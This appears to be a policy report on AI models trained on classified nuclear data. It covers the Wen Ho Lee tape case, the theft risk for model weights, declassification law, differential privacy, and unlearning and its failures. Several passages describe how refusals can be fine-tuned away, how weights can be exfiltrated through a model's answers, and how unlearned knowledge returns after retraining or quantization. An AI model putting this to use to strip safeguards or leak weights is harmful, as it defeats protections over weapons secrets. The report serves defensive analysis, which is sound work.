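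## What a thief would gain: the Los Alamos tapes and a stolen model

Classified knowledge can also leave a laboratory as copied files. Between 1993 and 1997, Wen Ho Lee, a mechanical engineer at Los Alamos, copied weapons codes, data and input files to portable tapes. He later pleaded guilty to one count of unlawfully keeping national defense information, and nobody proved that he had passed anything to another country. During the case, some of the most experienced US weapons scientists argued under oath about how much a stolen design library would help whoever had it, a question that a stolen model would also raise.

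### What Lee copied

Lee worked in X Division, which designs thermonuclear weapons, and held a Q clearance. The laboratory's computers had a secure partition for classified work and an open one that people without clearances could use. According to his federal indictment in New Mexico, Lee gathered files into 19 archives in 1993 and 1994, marked them as unclassified and moved them to the open partition. He then copied them to nine tapes on a computer outside the division. In 1997, after Los Alamos began letting staff attach tape drives to the secure system, he made a tenth tape directly from it.

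Prosecutors described 15 of the archives as Secret Restricted Data (RD) and four as Confidential RD. The source codes covered both stages of a thermonuclear weapon. One code came in two versions, one for a supercomputer and one for an ordinary workstation. The workstation version ran without modification but lacked some of the physics. Much of the rest was harmless, and in one archive 42 of the 55 files were unclassified.

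The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Report on the Government's Handling of the Investigation and Prosecution* (2001) puts the total copied at more than 800 megabytes, or over 400,000 pages. The attorney general and the FBI director told the Senate that the copying took nearly 40 hours on 70 days (Reno and Freeh, *Statement for the Record*, 2000).

Lee's lawyers called the indictment deceptive because the files were labeled only Protect As Restricted Data when he copied them, and investigators raised their classification later. Reno and Freeh replied that the Energy Department had told prosecutors before the indictment that the information was Secret RD, and that the department had not changed its assessment. Lee asked the court to strike the alleged classification levels from the indictment. The request was still pending two weeks before his plea, so apparently no court ever ruled on it.

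### The dispute over the tapes' value

At the first bail hearings, in December 1999, Stephen Younger, who directed nuclear weapons work at Los Alamos, testified that the files could "change the global strategic balance" if they fell into the wrong hands and were combined with "someone that knew how to use them". Judge James Parker kept Lee in jail.

By August 2000 the defence had its own experts. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico's *Memorandum Opinion* (2000) sets out their evidence. Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, said the tapes would be of very limited use to China or any other country with nuclear weapons, because such countries would prefer their own codes. Walter Goad, a retired Los Alamos scientist, thought only a group already deeply involved in weapons design could benefit from them, and only marginally. John Richter, a weapons designer, said they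 would not change the global balance of power but could shift a regional one. He doubted any country would build a bomb from them, partly because of the cost and the engineering.

Paul Robinson, a physicist who testified for the government, insisted that the tapes held everything a person would need to know to build a thermonuclear weapon, but he accepted that building one is hard even with a blueprint. The experts therefore disagreed mainly about how much of the information was secret and who could use it.

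Richter also told the court that perhaps 99 percent of the information was already in the open literature (Los Angeles Times, 2000). That percentage is a poor measure of the tapes' value, because the remaining one percent of 400,000 pages is 4,000 pages, and these would include the exact dimensions of US warheads. Reno and Freeh also objected that the defence experts had not reviewed the tapes.

Parker found all the scientists credible and concluded that the tapes no longer clearly deserved the government's label of "crown jewels". He ordered Lee's release under strict conditions, but an appeals court put the order on hold. Holmes (2000), in *Experts Wrangle Over Meaning of Judge's Bail Decision on Wen Ho Lee*, quotes a law professor who warned against reading too much into the ruling. Parker had decided only that the government had not justified keeping Lee in jail before trial.

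### The plea to one count

On 13 September 2000, Lee pleaded guilty to count 57, one of the 59 counts against him. In Lee (2000), *Factual Basis for Plea of Dr. Wen Ho Lee*, he admitted that he had copied one archive to one tape on an unsecure computer and kept the tape where he knew he was not allowed to have it. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico's *Transcript of Proceedings* (2000) records a sentence of the 278 days he had already served and an agreement to dismiss the other 58 counts. Lee also declared under oath that he had never let an unauthorized person have the tapes or intended to. He said he had destroyed them. Judge Parker apologized to him for the conditions of his detention.

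The case had grown out of an inquiry into how China got information about the W-88, a US warhead. The FBI never verified that Lee was responsible for that loss. The Congressional Research Service notes that the inquiry later moved to missile secrets and the Defense Department. Reno and Freeh maintained that there was circumstantial evidence that Lee intended to harm the United States, but acknowledged that the FBI had found no direct evidence that he gave classified information to a foreign government. The Senate Judiciary Committee thought the whole truth would probably never be known.

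Prosecutors accepted the plea partly to avoid a trial in which they would have had to disclose more classified information to answer the claim that the files were already public. A trial over a stolen model could be harder still. The prosecution might have to show that the weights reveal RD, and the defence could reply that the model had hallucinated its answers or that the unmodified base model gives the same ones. Count 57 avoided most of these problems because it concerned unauthorized possession. If a laboratory marked weights as classified when it trained them, prosecutors could more easily bring a similar charge without first proving what information the weights contain.

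### Four kinds of stolen goods

Lee's tapes combined an archive with several design codes. The table compares both with a single document and with a nuclear-trained model.

| | Document | Archive | Design code | Nuclear-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | About 0.2 MB for 100 pages of text | 0.6 GB for Sandia's text in the Chandler project | Under 1 GB for Lee's codes, data and input files | 140 GB for 70 billion parameters at 16 bits |
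| Completeness | One subject | Everything on file, including drafts and mistakes | Little use without data and input files | Unknown share of the training text, plus general science |
| Reliability | Depends on its authors | Reports may conflict, but a reader can compare them | Designers have checked it against tests | May mix true details with invented ones |
| Skill needed | A specialist to read it | Specialists and a lot of time | An experienced designer | Little to ask questions, much to check the answers |
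| Can the owner tell what was lost? | Usually, if the owner finds out about the theft | Yes, if the logs list the files | Yes, including the version | The owner can identify the file but not everything it reveals |

A model's size protects it less than the table suggests. Lee's tapes held 150 MB each, so a thief in the 1990s would have needed more than 930 of them for a 140 GB model. Today the model fits on a USB stick. Storing each weight in 4 bits would shrink the file to 35 GB, with some loss of quality. The 84 MB adapter from the earlier example would have fitted on one of Lee's tapes, and if its base model was public, the thief could download that.

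A model is at its weakest on reliability. Suppose a buyer needs 30 separate figures for a component and the model gets each one right 95 percent of the time. (These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the errors are independent.) The chance that all 30 are right is:

0.95³⁰ ≈ 21%

At 80 percent accuracy per figure, the chance that every figure is right falls to about 1 in 800. The wrong figures would look just as plausible as the right ones. A buyer could ask each question several times and distrust answers that vary, but a model can make the same mistake every time. A buyer of a stolen report, by contrast, knows that the laboratory's own specialists wrote down the figures.

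Los Alamos could work out what Lee had copied because it had good records. The computer system tied each transfer to his user number, investigators found a list of files in his office and an index of the tapes at his home, and the laboratory recovered the files he had deleted. Seven of the ten tapes were still missing. The government interviewed more than 1,000 witnesses and examined over a million computer files, but it didn't learn that Lee had made further copies until his lawyers disclosed it during plea talks. Copying leaves no mark on the original, whether it is a tape or a file of model weights.

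If a model were stolen, the laboratory would also not know how much of the training text the thief could extract. It would have to plan for the loss of all the text, even though the thief might recover only a fraction.

### Why a model could be worse than the files

Younger's warning depended on the thief finding somebody who knew how to use the codes. A model could supply some of that expertise by explaining the material, and it would also save the thief a long search. At two minutes a page, one person would need more than six years of full-time work to read the 400,000 pages that Lee copied:

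400,000 × 2 minutes ≈ 13,300 hours

13,300 ÷ 2,000 working hours a year ≈ 6.7 years

A model's user could ask questions about the same material on the first day and, more importantly, ask follow-up questions when something went wrong. A report describes what its authors did with their materials and machines. An engineer with different ones has to know which details matter and which can change, and a good model might be able to advise on that.

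A thief could also run the model without the laboratory's filters, and the laboratory would have no logs of what the thief asked. If the model refuses some questions, the thief can usually weaken the refusals with a little further training. Since the laboratory may have trained one model on data from many compartments, a single theft could expose material that it had kept separate.

### Why it might add little

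For people who want nuclear weapons, plutonium and highly enriched uranium have usually been harder to get than information. *Atomic Audit* (1998), a history of US nuclear spending edited by Stephen Schwartz, shows that the sites at Oak Ridge and Hanford, which made the material, accounted for more than 80 percent of the Manhattan Project's cost. Los Alamos, where the designers worked, accounted for about 4 percent. Stealing a model would not give a thief plutonium, and producing plutonium takes large plants that are hard to hide.

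The Nth Country Experiment suggests that design information was already only a modest obstacle in the 1960s. Livermore hired physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience, and asked them to design a nuclear weapon from public sources alone. By 1967, after about three person-years of work, they had produced a design that the laboratory's specialists judged credible. If a basic design takes three person-years, a model that did the work instantly would save only a small part of the labor in a program that employs thousands of people. But these were well-trained physicists with computing support from a weapons laboratory, and nobody built their design. An archive would also add details of the compact, thoroughly tested weapons in the US stockpile, which the experiment did not try to design.

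Even with a good design, people need skills that are hard to write down. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, 1995) argues from interviews with weapons designers that much of this work depends on tacit knowledge, which people gain by practice and by working with experts. Designers, for example, have to judge when they can trust a code's result. MacKenzie and Spinardi also note that countries with detailed information about earlier bombs still needed years to make their own. The spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a description of the US plutonium bomb in 1945, but the Soviets did not test their copy until 1949, though they also had to produce the plutonium in that time.

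A model trained on reports cannot learn what nobody recorded, but a weapons laboratory's archive may contain more practical knowledge than a textbook, such as records of failed batches and successful repairs. Los Alamos also interviewed its experts to build the knowledge graph for Terrier. The argument from tacit knowledge weakens as a laboratory records more of its retiring experts' know-how and trains a model on it.

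The best experiment on whether chatbots can replace practical skill comes from biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work with either language models and the internet or the internet alone. About four people with language models (5.2 percent) completed the core set of tasks, compared with about five people without them (6.6 percent). With numbers this small, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit or harm. The group with language models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks.

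The trial is only a distant analogy for a stolen weapons model. Its participants were beginners, whereas a government would use trained engineers. The participants used commercial models from mid-2025, which had no access to a secret archive and are weaker than today's. Biologists can also grow more of their material, while a bomb program has to produce or steal every kilogram. The trial does support Goad's view to some extent, since most beginners did not become competent practitioners even with good answers.

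### Three kinds of buyer

An established nuclear state would gain the least help with building weapons, for the reason Agnew gave, but it might learn a great deal about US weapons, including their weaknesses and the problems engineers have found as the weapons age. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Parker accepted in December 1999 that the information on Lee's tapes could have devastating consequences for the US weapons program and missile defences if it fell into other hands. A large nuclear power is also the most capable thief and the best able to check a stolen model's answers, because its experts can compare them with their own test results and discard the false ones.

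A new proliferator, a country with engineers and perhaps some fissile material but no tested weapon, could gain the most in design and manufacturing. A model might help it avoid dead ends, choose which experiments to run and solve production problems. This fits Richter's view that the tapes could shift a regional balance. But the country would have no test results to check the answers against, and a single confidently worded error could waste months or some of its scarce material. It would probably get more from a model and the underlying reports together than from either alone, because it could find a figure with the model and confirm it in the reports.

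For a non-state group, getting nuclear material is by far the biggest obstacle. A model trained on the designs of precisely engineered stockpile weapons would be of little use to people who cannot make the parts. The exception is Sigma 20 information on improvised devices, which could help people with few resources. A laboratory would be wise to keep Sigma 20 reports out of any broad model, even if all the model's users are authorized to read them.

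### Guarding weights against states and insiders

The main public study of how to protect weights is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, a research institute. They identified 38 ways to steal or misuse weights, from hacking to bribery, and defined five levels of security. The lowest is meant to stop amateurs, and the highest to withstand most top-priority operations by the most capable states. Their advice includes keeping few copies, giving few people access, and planning for disloyal staff as well as outside hackers.

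AI companies have adopted some of these measures. In May 2025, Anthropic announced that it required a second person to approve some kinds of access to its model weights and that it limited how fast data could leave the systems holding them. It did not claim that these protections would stop sophisticated insiders or the most capable state attackers, who are the main threats to a weapons laboratory.

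Limits on outgoing data work because weights are large. If a system lets out no more than 10 KB a second, a thief needs:

140 GB ÷ 10 KB per second = 14 million seconds ≈ 162 days

A thief would need less than two and a half hours to transfer the 84 MB adapter out. Keeping the adapter separate from the base model is convenient for a laboratory, but it also puts the secrets in a file small enough to smuggle.

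A patient attacker might hide pieces of the weights in a model's ordinary answers. Rinberg and colleagues (2025) tested a defence in which a separate computer recalculates the answers and flags words the model would have been unlikely to produce. They estimated that this would make such a theft more than 200 times slower. The defence would not detect someone copying the weights to a drive and carrying it out.

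In 1993, Los Alamos already had versions of the isolated networks, guards and cleared staff that weapons laboratories have today. Lee could still move files to the open partition because the system relied on a cleared user to verify that they were unclassified. The computers recorded his transfers, and the laboratory was running software to detect unusual activity, yet the files stayed on the open partition until he deleted them in early 1999. Once he could attach a tape drive to the secure system, he no longer needed the open partition.

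To protect model weights, a laboratory could require two people to approve every copy, disable the ports on machines that hold the weights, and encrypt the files with keys that never leave the approved hardware. A stolen drive would then be useless without the hardware or the key. Someone also has to read the logs promptly. These measures are harder to apply to a project like Chandler, which sends copies of the weights between laboratories in every round of training. Each transfer gives an insider another opportunity to steal them, whereas a model that stays on one machine needs no routine copying.

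## Whether weights could ever be declassified

A laboratory would have to guard a model trained on classified nuclear data until it destroyed the model or an authorized official declassified it. The Energy Department and its predecessors have declassified much nuclear information since 1946, and reviewers release old documents by deleting the passages that are still secret. Weights have no passages to delete, so a reviewer would need another reason to believe that the model does not reveal Restricted Data (RD).

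### Who may declassify Restricted Data

Section 142 of the Atomic Energy Act directs the Department of Energy to determine which Restricted Data (RD) can be published "without undue risk to the common defense and security". Data that passes this test stops being RD. If the data relates mainly to the military use of weapons, the energy and defense departments must decide jointly, and the President decides if they disagree.

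Under Part 1045 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the director of the department's Office of Environment, Health, Safety and Security decides whether to declassify RD, using the same criteria that officials use to classify new information. Besides those already described, the criteria include whether publication would help an enemy develop countermeasures, harm foreign relations or make a government program cheaper to run. Officials may not keep information secret to hide a mistake or avoid embarrassment. The department must review its classification guides at least every five years, and members of the public can propose facts for release.

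RD never becomes unclassified just because time has passed. Declassifying it always takes "positive action by an authorized person", even if the RD is in a document whose other classified information has reached its release date. The Federal Register (2018) attributes this to the sensitivity of RD. The Department of Energy's 1997 weaponization panel, which wanted officials to justify classifying information, also opposed automatic release dates. It reasoned that weapons information is mostly scientific and technical, so it stays valuable to adversaries for a long time.

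Part 1045 could still expire. Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) reports that the Department of Energy withdrew its direct final rule on expiry dates but that a matching proposal was still pending in July.

Part 1045 defines declassification as a determination by officials either that information no longer needs protection or that matter "no longer contains or reveals classified information". A model could therefore be declassified because its facts were no longer secret, or because it did not reveal the ones that still were. Only reviewers authorized by the department can make the second determination for matter marked as RD, and they must base it on classification guides.

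### How the fusion release worked

In December 1993, the Department of Energy decided to declassify parts of Livermore's laser fusion program under Secretary Hazel O'Leary's "openness initiative". Physics Today's *Veil of Secrecy is Lifted from Parts of Livermore's Laser Fusion Program* (1994) reports that significant aspects of the experiments and computer models had been secret because of their possible relevance to weapons. The department noted that foreign researchers were publishing work, much of which duplicated earlier US results that had never been made public.

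Officials released the program's files gradually. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data Declassification Decisions, 1946 to the Present* (2002) explains that a declassification action changes the status of a specific fact or concept, which reviewers then look for in documents. One decision may allow the release of thousands of documents in whole or in part, but a document that contains other secrets stays classified until someone removes them.

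The decisions on the list can be very narrow. One entry from 1997 releases "without elaboration" the yields of 13 nuclear tests from the Plowshare program, which studied peaceful uses for nuclear explosions. Many entries include exceptions, as does Moury's one-sentence determination on LASNEX. The Department of Energy's 2026 booklet for reviewers still lists terms from inertial confinement fusion among the words that should prompt them to refer a classified document to the department. Reviewers therefore still need to read the documents, despite the release of the 1990s.

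Model weights have no lines or pages, so reviewing them the way documents are reviewed would be impossible. When a member of the public requests a document that may contain RD, Part 1045 generally requires a line-by-line review. The U.S. Code also bars agencies from declassifying certain historical records until they have been checked page by page for RD and Formerly Restricted Data. The booklet mentions an exception for series of files that are "highly unlikely" to contain either. If the Defense Department trained a model on old military files and the model counted as one of these historical records, the law would require a page-by-page review that its reviewers could not carry out.

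### Waiting for the facts to be declassified

The simplest route is to wait until the department has declassified every secret in the training data, which avoids having to look inside the weights. But some of the secrets may never be declassified, since detailed designs of nuclear explosives are presumed to be RD under Part 1045 even after the weapons are retired.

The department's list gives an idea of how long the wait might be. In 1957, officials disclosed that contractors were studying two kinds of nuclear-powered aircraft engine. They kept releasing facts about the program until 1972, although it had produced no weapon in military use and the government had canceled it more than a decade earlier.

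A model must wait for the last secret in its training data. Suppose the data covers 20 classified topics and each has a 90 percent chance of being declassified within 50 years. (These figures are invented, and the calculation treats the decisions as independent.) The chance that all 20 will be declassified by then is:

0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%

With 200 topics, the chance is less than one in a billion. Officials often release related topics together, as they did for fusion, so real decisions are not independent. An adapter trained only on reports about the fusion topics released in 1993 might therefore qualify for declassification, but one trained on a broad weapons archive almost certainly would not.

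Someone would also have to check that the list of topics was complete, which means reading the training data. Using the earlier figures of 2 KB of text per page and two minutes to read one, the 0.6 GB that Sandia contributed to Chandler would take:

300,000 pages × 2 minutes = 10,000 hours

The review would take one person five years of full-time work. Even then, the collection might be classified by compilation, or the model might combine several declassified facts into one that is still secret.

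### Proving that the model does not reveal the data

A laboratory could instead try to show that the weights do not reveal the secrets they were trained on. Extraction tests cannot show this, because testers who find nothing may have asked the wrong questions. Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee that does not depend on which questions are asked.

The guarantee compares two training runs, one on a dataset *D* and one on *D*′, which is the same dataset with one record added or removed. Training involves random choices, so each run could produce many different models. Let *S* be any set of possible models, such as all those that would state a particular fact when asked. The training method is differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every *S*:

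Pr[model from *D* is in *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[model from *D*′ is in *S*] + δ

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives a stronger guarantee because it requires the two probabilities to be closer together. The other number, δ (delta), is a small allowance for cases that exceed the e^ε limit.

Developers usually get this guarantee by changing how they calculate each training step. They compute a separate gradient for every record in the batch and shrink any gradient longer than a fixed limit, so no record has too much influence. Then they sum the gradients, add random noise and update the weights. The noise hides whether any one record was used, but it also makes the model worse.

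VaultGemma, which Google released in September 2025, has 1 billion parameters and was at the time the largest open model trained with differential privacy from the start. Google trained it on 13 trillion tokens of text. The privacy guarantee applies to sequences of 1,024 tokens, with ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Google found no detectable memorization when it prompted the model with 50-token openings from the training data. However, training with differential privacy lowered the model's quality, and VaultGemma performed roughly as well as GPT-2, a model of similar size from 2019.

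At ε = 2, the multiplier is e², or about 7.4. If a fact occurs in one sequence, and a model trained without that sequence would have a one in a million chance of outputting the fact, then a model trained with the sequence has a chance of at most 7.4 in a million, plus the tiny δ. A reviewer might reasonably accept this for a fact that the base model had almost no chance of producing.

The trouble is that the guarantee covers records, and the Atomic Energy Act protects facts. If the same fact occurs in several sequences, removing one of them leaves the others. To compare training with and without the fact, the guarantee has to cover removing all of them, and the limits grow quickly:

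| Sequences containing the fact | Multiplier | Allowance added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | e² ≈ 7.4 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 5 | e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000 | About 4 in 10 million |
| 10 | e²⁰ ≈ 490 million | About 0.8% |
| 50 | e¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2.7 × 10⁴³ | More than 100% |

A probability can't exceed 100 percent, so the last row sets no limit. The allowance alone passes 100 percent once a fact appears in 13 sequences. The model won't necessarily reveal the fact at that point, but the mathematics no longer rules it out, and Google cautioned that VaultGemma can generally provide information that appears in many training sequences.

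Weapons archives repeat facts constantly. A 100-page report with 0.2 MB of text would fill about 50 sequences of 1,024 tokens, and it might mention the same component on every page. Removing duplicate documents would not remove this repetition, because it occurs within the report and the wording may change each time.

The laboratory could define a record more broadly, for example as all the text about one component. The guarantee would then correspond more closely to the secret, but staff would need to find every passage that discussed the component, including indirect references. Alternatively, the laboratory could choose a smaller ε, but keeping the total at 2 for a fact that appears in 50 sequences would require an ε of 0.04 per sequence, and therefore much more noise.

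That noise would be especially damaging with a small archive. VaultGemma's training data contained about 12.7 billion sequences, while Sandia's 150 million tokens would make only about 146,000. With so few sequences, the noise could easily obscure what the model was supposed to learn. Differential privacy suits data in which each secret appears in only one record, such as a patient's address. It could help protect the rare details in a weapons archive, but not the facts that appear in it most often.

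### Removing the knowledge

Unlearning methods train a finished model further to suppress chosen knowledge. For instance, developers might train it to give wrong or uninformative answers about a subject, while also training it on ordinary text so that it keeps its other abilities. The model may then fail every question about the subject, but a reviewer still has to find out whether the knowledge is gone or only suppressed.

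In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger tested whether facts remain in a model's weights after unlearning. They applied unlearning methods to a set of facts, then retrained the model on some of them and asked it about the rest. The facts could not be worked out from one another, so any improvement on the rest had to come from information still in the weights. For knowledge from the model's original training, retraining recovered 88 percent of the accuracy the model had before unlearning.

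An invented model with three weights shows how this can happen. Two weights store the secret numbers 5 and 7. The third is a gate, which multiplies both numbers before the model gives its answers:

first answer = gate × 5

second answer = gate × 7

At first the gate is 1 and both answers are correct. The quickest way to suppress them is to lower the gate to 0. The answers are then both 0, but the 5 and the 7 are still in the file. Now suppose that someone who knows only the first number retrains the model to answer 5. While the gate is closed, changing the stored number has no effect on the answer, so gradient descent opens the gate instead. If the training steps are small, the gate ends up at about 0.98, and the second answer becomes:

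0.98 × 7 ≈ 6.9

The person has almost recovered a secret they never knew. A real model has no single gate like this, but retraining it on a few facts can similarly restore its use of many others. In the nuclear case, public facts about weapons might be enough to start this recovery.

Unlearned knowledge can come back even without retraining. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang et al., 2025) examines unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities. The models retained an average of 21 percent of the knowledge they were meant to forget, and 83 percent when their weights were stored in 4 bits. These methods change the weights only slightly, and rounding can reverse the changes. For example, if unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.54, and the nearest value the compressed file can store is 0.5, both versions round to 0.5.

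Deeb and Roger's 88 percent figure may overstate the problem for a weapons laboratory. They found that unlearning appeared more robust when the model had learned the facts during later fine-tuning, as it would at a laboratory that started with a commercial model. But they warned against relying on tests of this easier case, and their result does not prove to a reviewer that a particular secret is gone.

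Releasing an unlearned model could also give outsiders a rough idea of what the laboratory wanted to hide. If the base model were public, anyone could compare the two and look for subjects on which the released model's answers had become unusually poor.

### Distillation and filtering

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Bruce W. Lee and colleagues (2025) found a more robust method. They first trained a model that had the unwanted abilities to imitate one that had never been trained on the unwanted material. The two models then behaved alike, but a little further training brought the first model's old abilities back. When they instead trained a new student model, with random starting weights, on the outputs of a model that had undergone unlearning, the student copied the behavior without inheriting the hidden abilities.

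Training a new student takes a lot of computing, so they also developed a compromise called UNDO. It adds random noise to a copy of the unlearned model's weights, which damages both useful and unwanted knowledge, and then trains the copy to imitate the unlearned model. More noise removes more knowledge but takes more training to repair. In tests with synthetic language and arithmetic tasks, the strongest version resisted retraining as well as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and used 60 to 80 percent as much computing.

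This would clean a nuclear-trained model better than unlearning alone, but UNDO's student still starts from weights that have been exposed to secrets. The experiments on subliminal learning are another reason to avoid a student that shares the teacher's base. Even a student with random starting weights could learn a classified fact if the classified teacher still revealed it in the outputs used for training. A reviewer would have to check those outputs and trust that filters had caught everything, which is little better than having to check the weights.

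Filtering avoids the problem by keeping unwanted text out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed text relevant to biological weapons, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The models were no worse at unrelated tasks, and they resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. That was more than ten times as much retraining as models protected by existing post-training methods could resist. The 300 million tokens are twice as much text as Sandia first contributed to Chandler.

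In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest filtered model knew about as much medicine as an unfiltered model trained with 7,000 times less compute. Filtering by token also did less damage to the model's knowledge of related subjects than filtering by document. This could matter for a weapons archive, where one classified figure may appear on a page of harmless metallurgy.

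Neither experiment shows that a filter can find every secret. The goal in both was to make models bad at a whole subject, which a filter can do even if it misses a few documents. For RD, one missed sentence may keep the model classified. Filtering also has to happen before training, so it cannot remove secrets from an existing model.

Another approach is to decide before training which weights will hold the unwanted knowledge. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Igor Shilov and colleagues reserved some of a model's weights for a chosen subject, directed the training updates from that subject's text into them, and later set those weights to zero. Relearning the subject then took seven times as many steps as it did after a standard unlearning method. A laboratory that starts with a finished model can separate the knowledge more completely by training an adapter and keeping it unmerged.

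### What a reviewer could accept

Attacks can prove that knowledge remains after unlearning, but none of the unlearning results can prove that it is gone, because a failed attack shows only that one method did not work. New methods appear every year, and a published model cannot be recalled. If the department declassified weights because they resisted the attacks known in 2026, it would be relying on nobody finding a better attack during the decades in which weapons information stays valuable.

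Reviewers could more safely rely on evidence of where the weights came from. The laboratory would start from a copy of the base model made before any classified training and use a cryptographic hash to confirm that it matched the supplier's original. It would then train this copy only on documents that authorized reviewers had found to be unclassified, so the new weights would not derive from any classified weights or outputs. Reviewers could check the list of training files and the training program, and a second team could repeat the run. Reviewers would still need to consider whether the collection as a whole was classified by compilation.

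The computing would be cheap. Chandler's team took 15 hours to train an 8-billion-parameter model on Sandia's 709 million tokens of public papers. For 150 million tokens, at the same rate and with the same number of passes, rebuilding would take:

15 hours × 150 ÷ 709 ≈ 3.2 hours

Nearly all the cost would come from reviewing the documents, and the laboratory could reduce it by using reports the department had already released. Unlearning needs only a short training run, but no review can establish what classified information remains in the model. Distillation needs much more computing, and the student model is still derived from a classified one.

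The rebuilt model would lack whatever useful skills the first one had gained from classified reports. Some of those skills might be harmless, but nobody has a reliable way to keep them while leaving out the secrets. On a classified network, the laboratory could partly make up for the loss by retrieving relevant reports and adding them to the rebuilt model's prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when it was in the prompt.

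The department could put this into a classification guide. A topic like the LASNEX decision might state that a model is unclassified if the laboratory built it from a specified public base and reviewed unclassified text. The guide could also require extraction tests and retraining attacks to check for mistakes in the review. If these produced a result that the base model could not, the new model would go back to the reviewers. A clean result would support the training records but could not replace them.

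If the public base model could already work out a classified fact, the rebuilt model would reveal no more than the public one. But reviewers could not announce that the answer was correct, because Part 1045 forbids people with access to RD from confirming suspected secrets in the open literature. They might have to withhold the rebuilt model without explaining why. Even if they released it, the weights from the first, classified training run would remain secret, and the laboratory would still have to store or destroy them.

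## Retiring a classified model

A laboratory that stops using a model trained on classified nuclear weapons data must follow federal records rules before deleting it. Department of Energy Order 452.8A requires sites to keep as few copies of nuclear weapon data as possible and to destroy classified matter according to records schedules, which set how long an agency must keep each kind of record. Federal law forbids agencies from destroying a record without such a schedule. If a model helped engineers decide whether to replace a warhead component, the government may have to keep the model even after the laboratory wants to destroy it.

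### How the National Archives treats a model

The National Archives, which approves the schedules, explained how the law applies to AI in a memo dated 21 August (Government Executive, *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records*, 2026). Under the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, a commercial product such as ChatGPT is probably not a record. Software is a record if an agency creates it, pays a contractor to create it, or modifies a commercial product so much that "the coding is unique".

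On this test, Los Alamos could probably remove OpenAI's unmodified models from Venado without a schedule. A fine-tuned model is a harder case because fine-tuning changes the weights but usually not the program's code, so a literal reader could argue that the coding is not unique. But the National Archives also lists models written "by or for the agency" as likely records, and the changed weights distinguish the laboratory's version from everyone else's. The safer reading is that training on Restricted Data (RD) makes a commercial product a federal record as well as classified matter.

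Agencies need not keep every record permanently. The general schedules, which cover records common to many agencies, include software that agencies develop themselves. They also let an agency destroy an "intermediary" record after using it to create the next one, which seems to fit the checkpoints that engineers save during training.

Training data is harder to dispose of. The National Archives says that copies of agency records used to train AI are likely to be records themselves, and its general schedules do not cover data that an agency keeps separately for training. It is considering adding such data to the schedules, but until it does, an agency needs its own approved schedule before it can destroy the data. Yet a training set made from laboratory reports duplicates documents already in the archive, and Order 452.8A directs sites to minimize duplicates. The Department of Energy may already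 have a suitable schedule. If it doesn't, it would be sensible to get one before training begins.

If an engineer uses a model's answer in a weapons report, the report follows the schedule for that kind of report, and the use of AI is "secondary". Keeping the report therefore does not automatically require keeping the model. The agency must still decide whether the model is a record, based partly on whether officials relied on it to make decisions. In practice, the two sets of rules are compatible for most duplicates, but deciding what to do with the last copy is difficult.

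### Finding every copy

The file that employees query is only one of many that a laboratory must find. The table lists the others.

| Item | Why it exists | Why staff might miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints | To restart a failed training run | They sit in temporary storage under automatic names |
| Optimizer states | To resume training smoothly | They may be in separate files beside the checkpoints |
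| Adapters | To specialize an unchanged base model | They are small, and someone may have merged them into other models |
| Compressed copies | To run faster or on smaller machines | Their hashes differ from the original's |
| Derivative models | To do another job | They may have a different name, size and owner |
| Search indexes | To retrieve documents for the model | They may belong to another system |
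| Caches | To avoid repeating calculations | They can spill from memory onto a drive |
| Backups | To recover from accidents | They also hold many unrelated files |

These files can be much larger than the model. A common training program, Adam, keeps two running averages for every weight, usually at 4 bytes each. For a 140 GB model with 70 billion parameters:

running averages = 70 billion × 2 × 4 bytes = 560 GB

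A checkpoint that includes both the weights and the averages takes up 700 GB, so ten take up 7 TB, 50 times as much as the finished model. The averages are also sensitive. With a common setting, each training step's contribution to the average gradient shrinks by a tenth at every later step and falls below 1 percent of its original size after 44 steps (0.9⁴⁴ ≈ 0.0097). That average therefore mostly reflects the last few dozen batches of text. Contributions to the other average, of squared gradients, shrink more slowly.

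Searching for the model's cryptographic hash will find exact copies, even renamed ones, but not compressed ones. Software can often recognize a compressed or fine-tuned copy by comparing its weights with the original's, because most of the weights change only slightly. It can't recognize a distilled model that started from random weights this way. To find distilled models, the laboratory needs records made as models are trained and copied, showing each model's parent, its training data and every machine that received it. A run like Chandler's would have 48 transfers of the weights to record.

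Staff also have to decide what else to destroy. They can keep a search index if the replacement model will use it. A distilled model still in service is a harder case, because it may reveal the same secrets as the larger model the laboratory has just destroyed.

### Destroying the copies

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes general federal guidance on erasing storage devices. The current edition, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), replaced one from 2014. In a draft from July 2025, NIST distinguished three methods. Clearing prevents simple recovery through the device's normal interface. Purging makes recovery infeasible even with the best laboratory techniques but can leave the device usable. Destroying makes recovery equally infeasible and leaves the device unusable.

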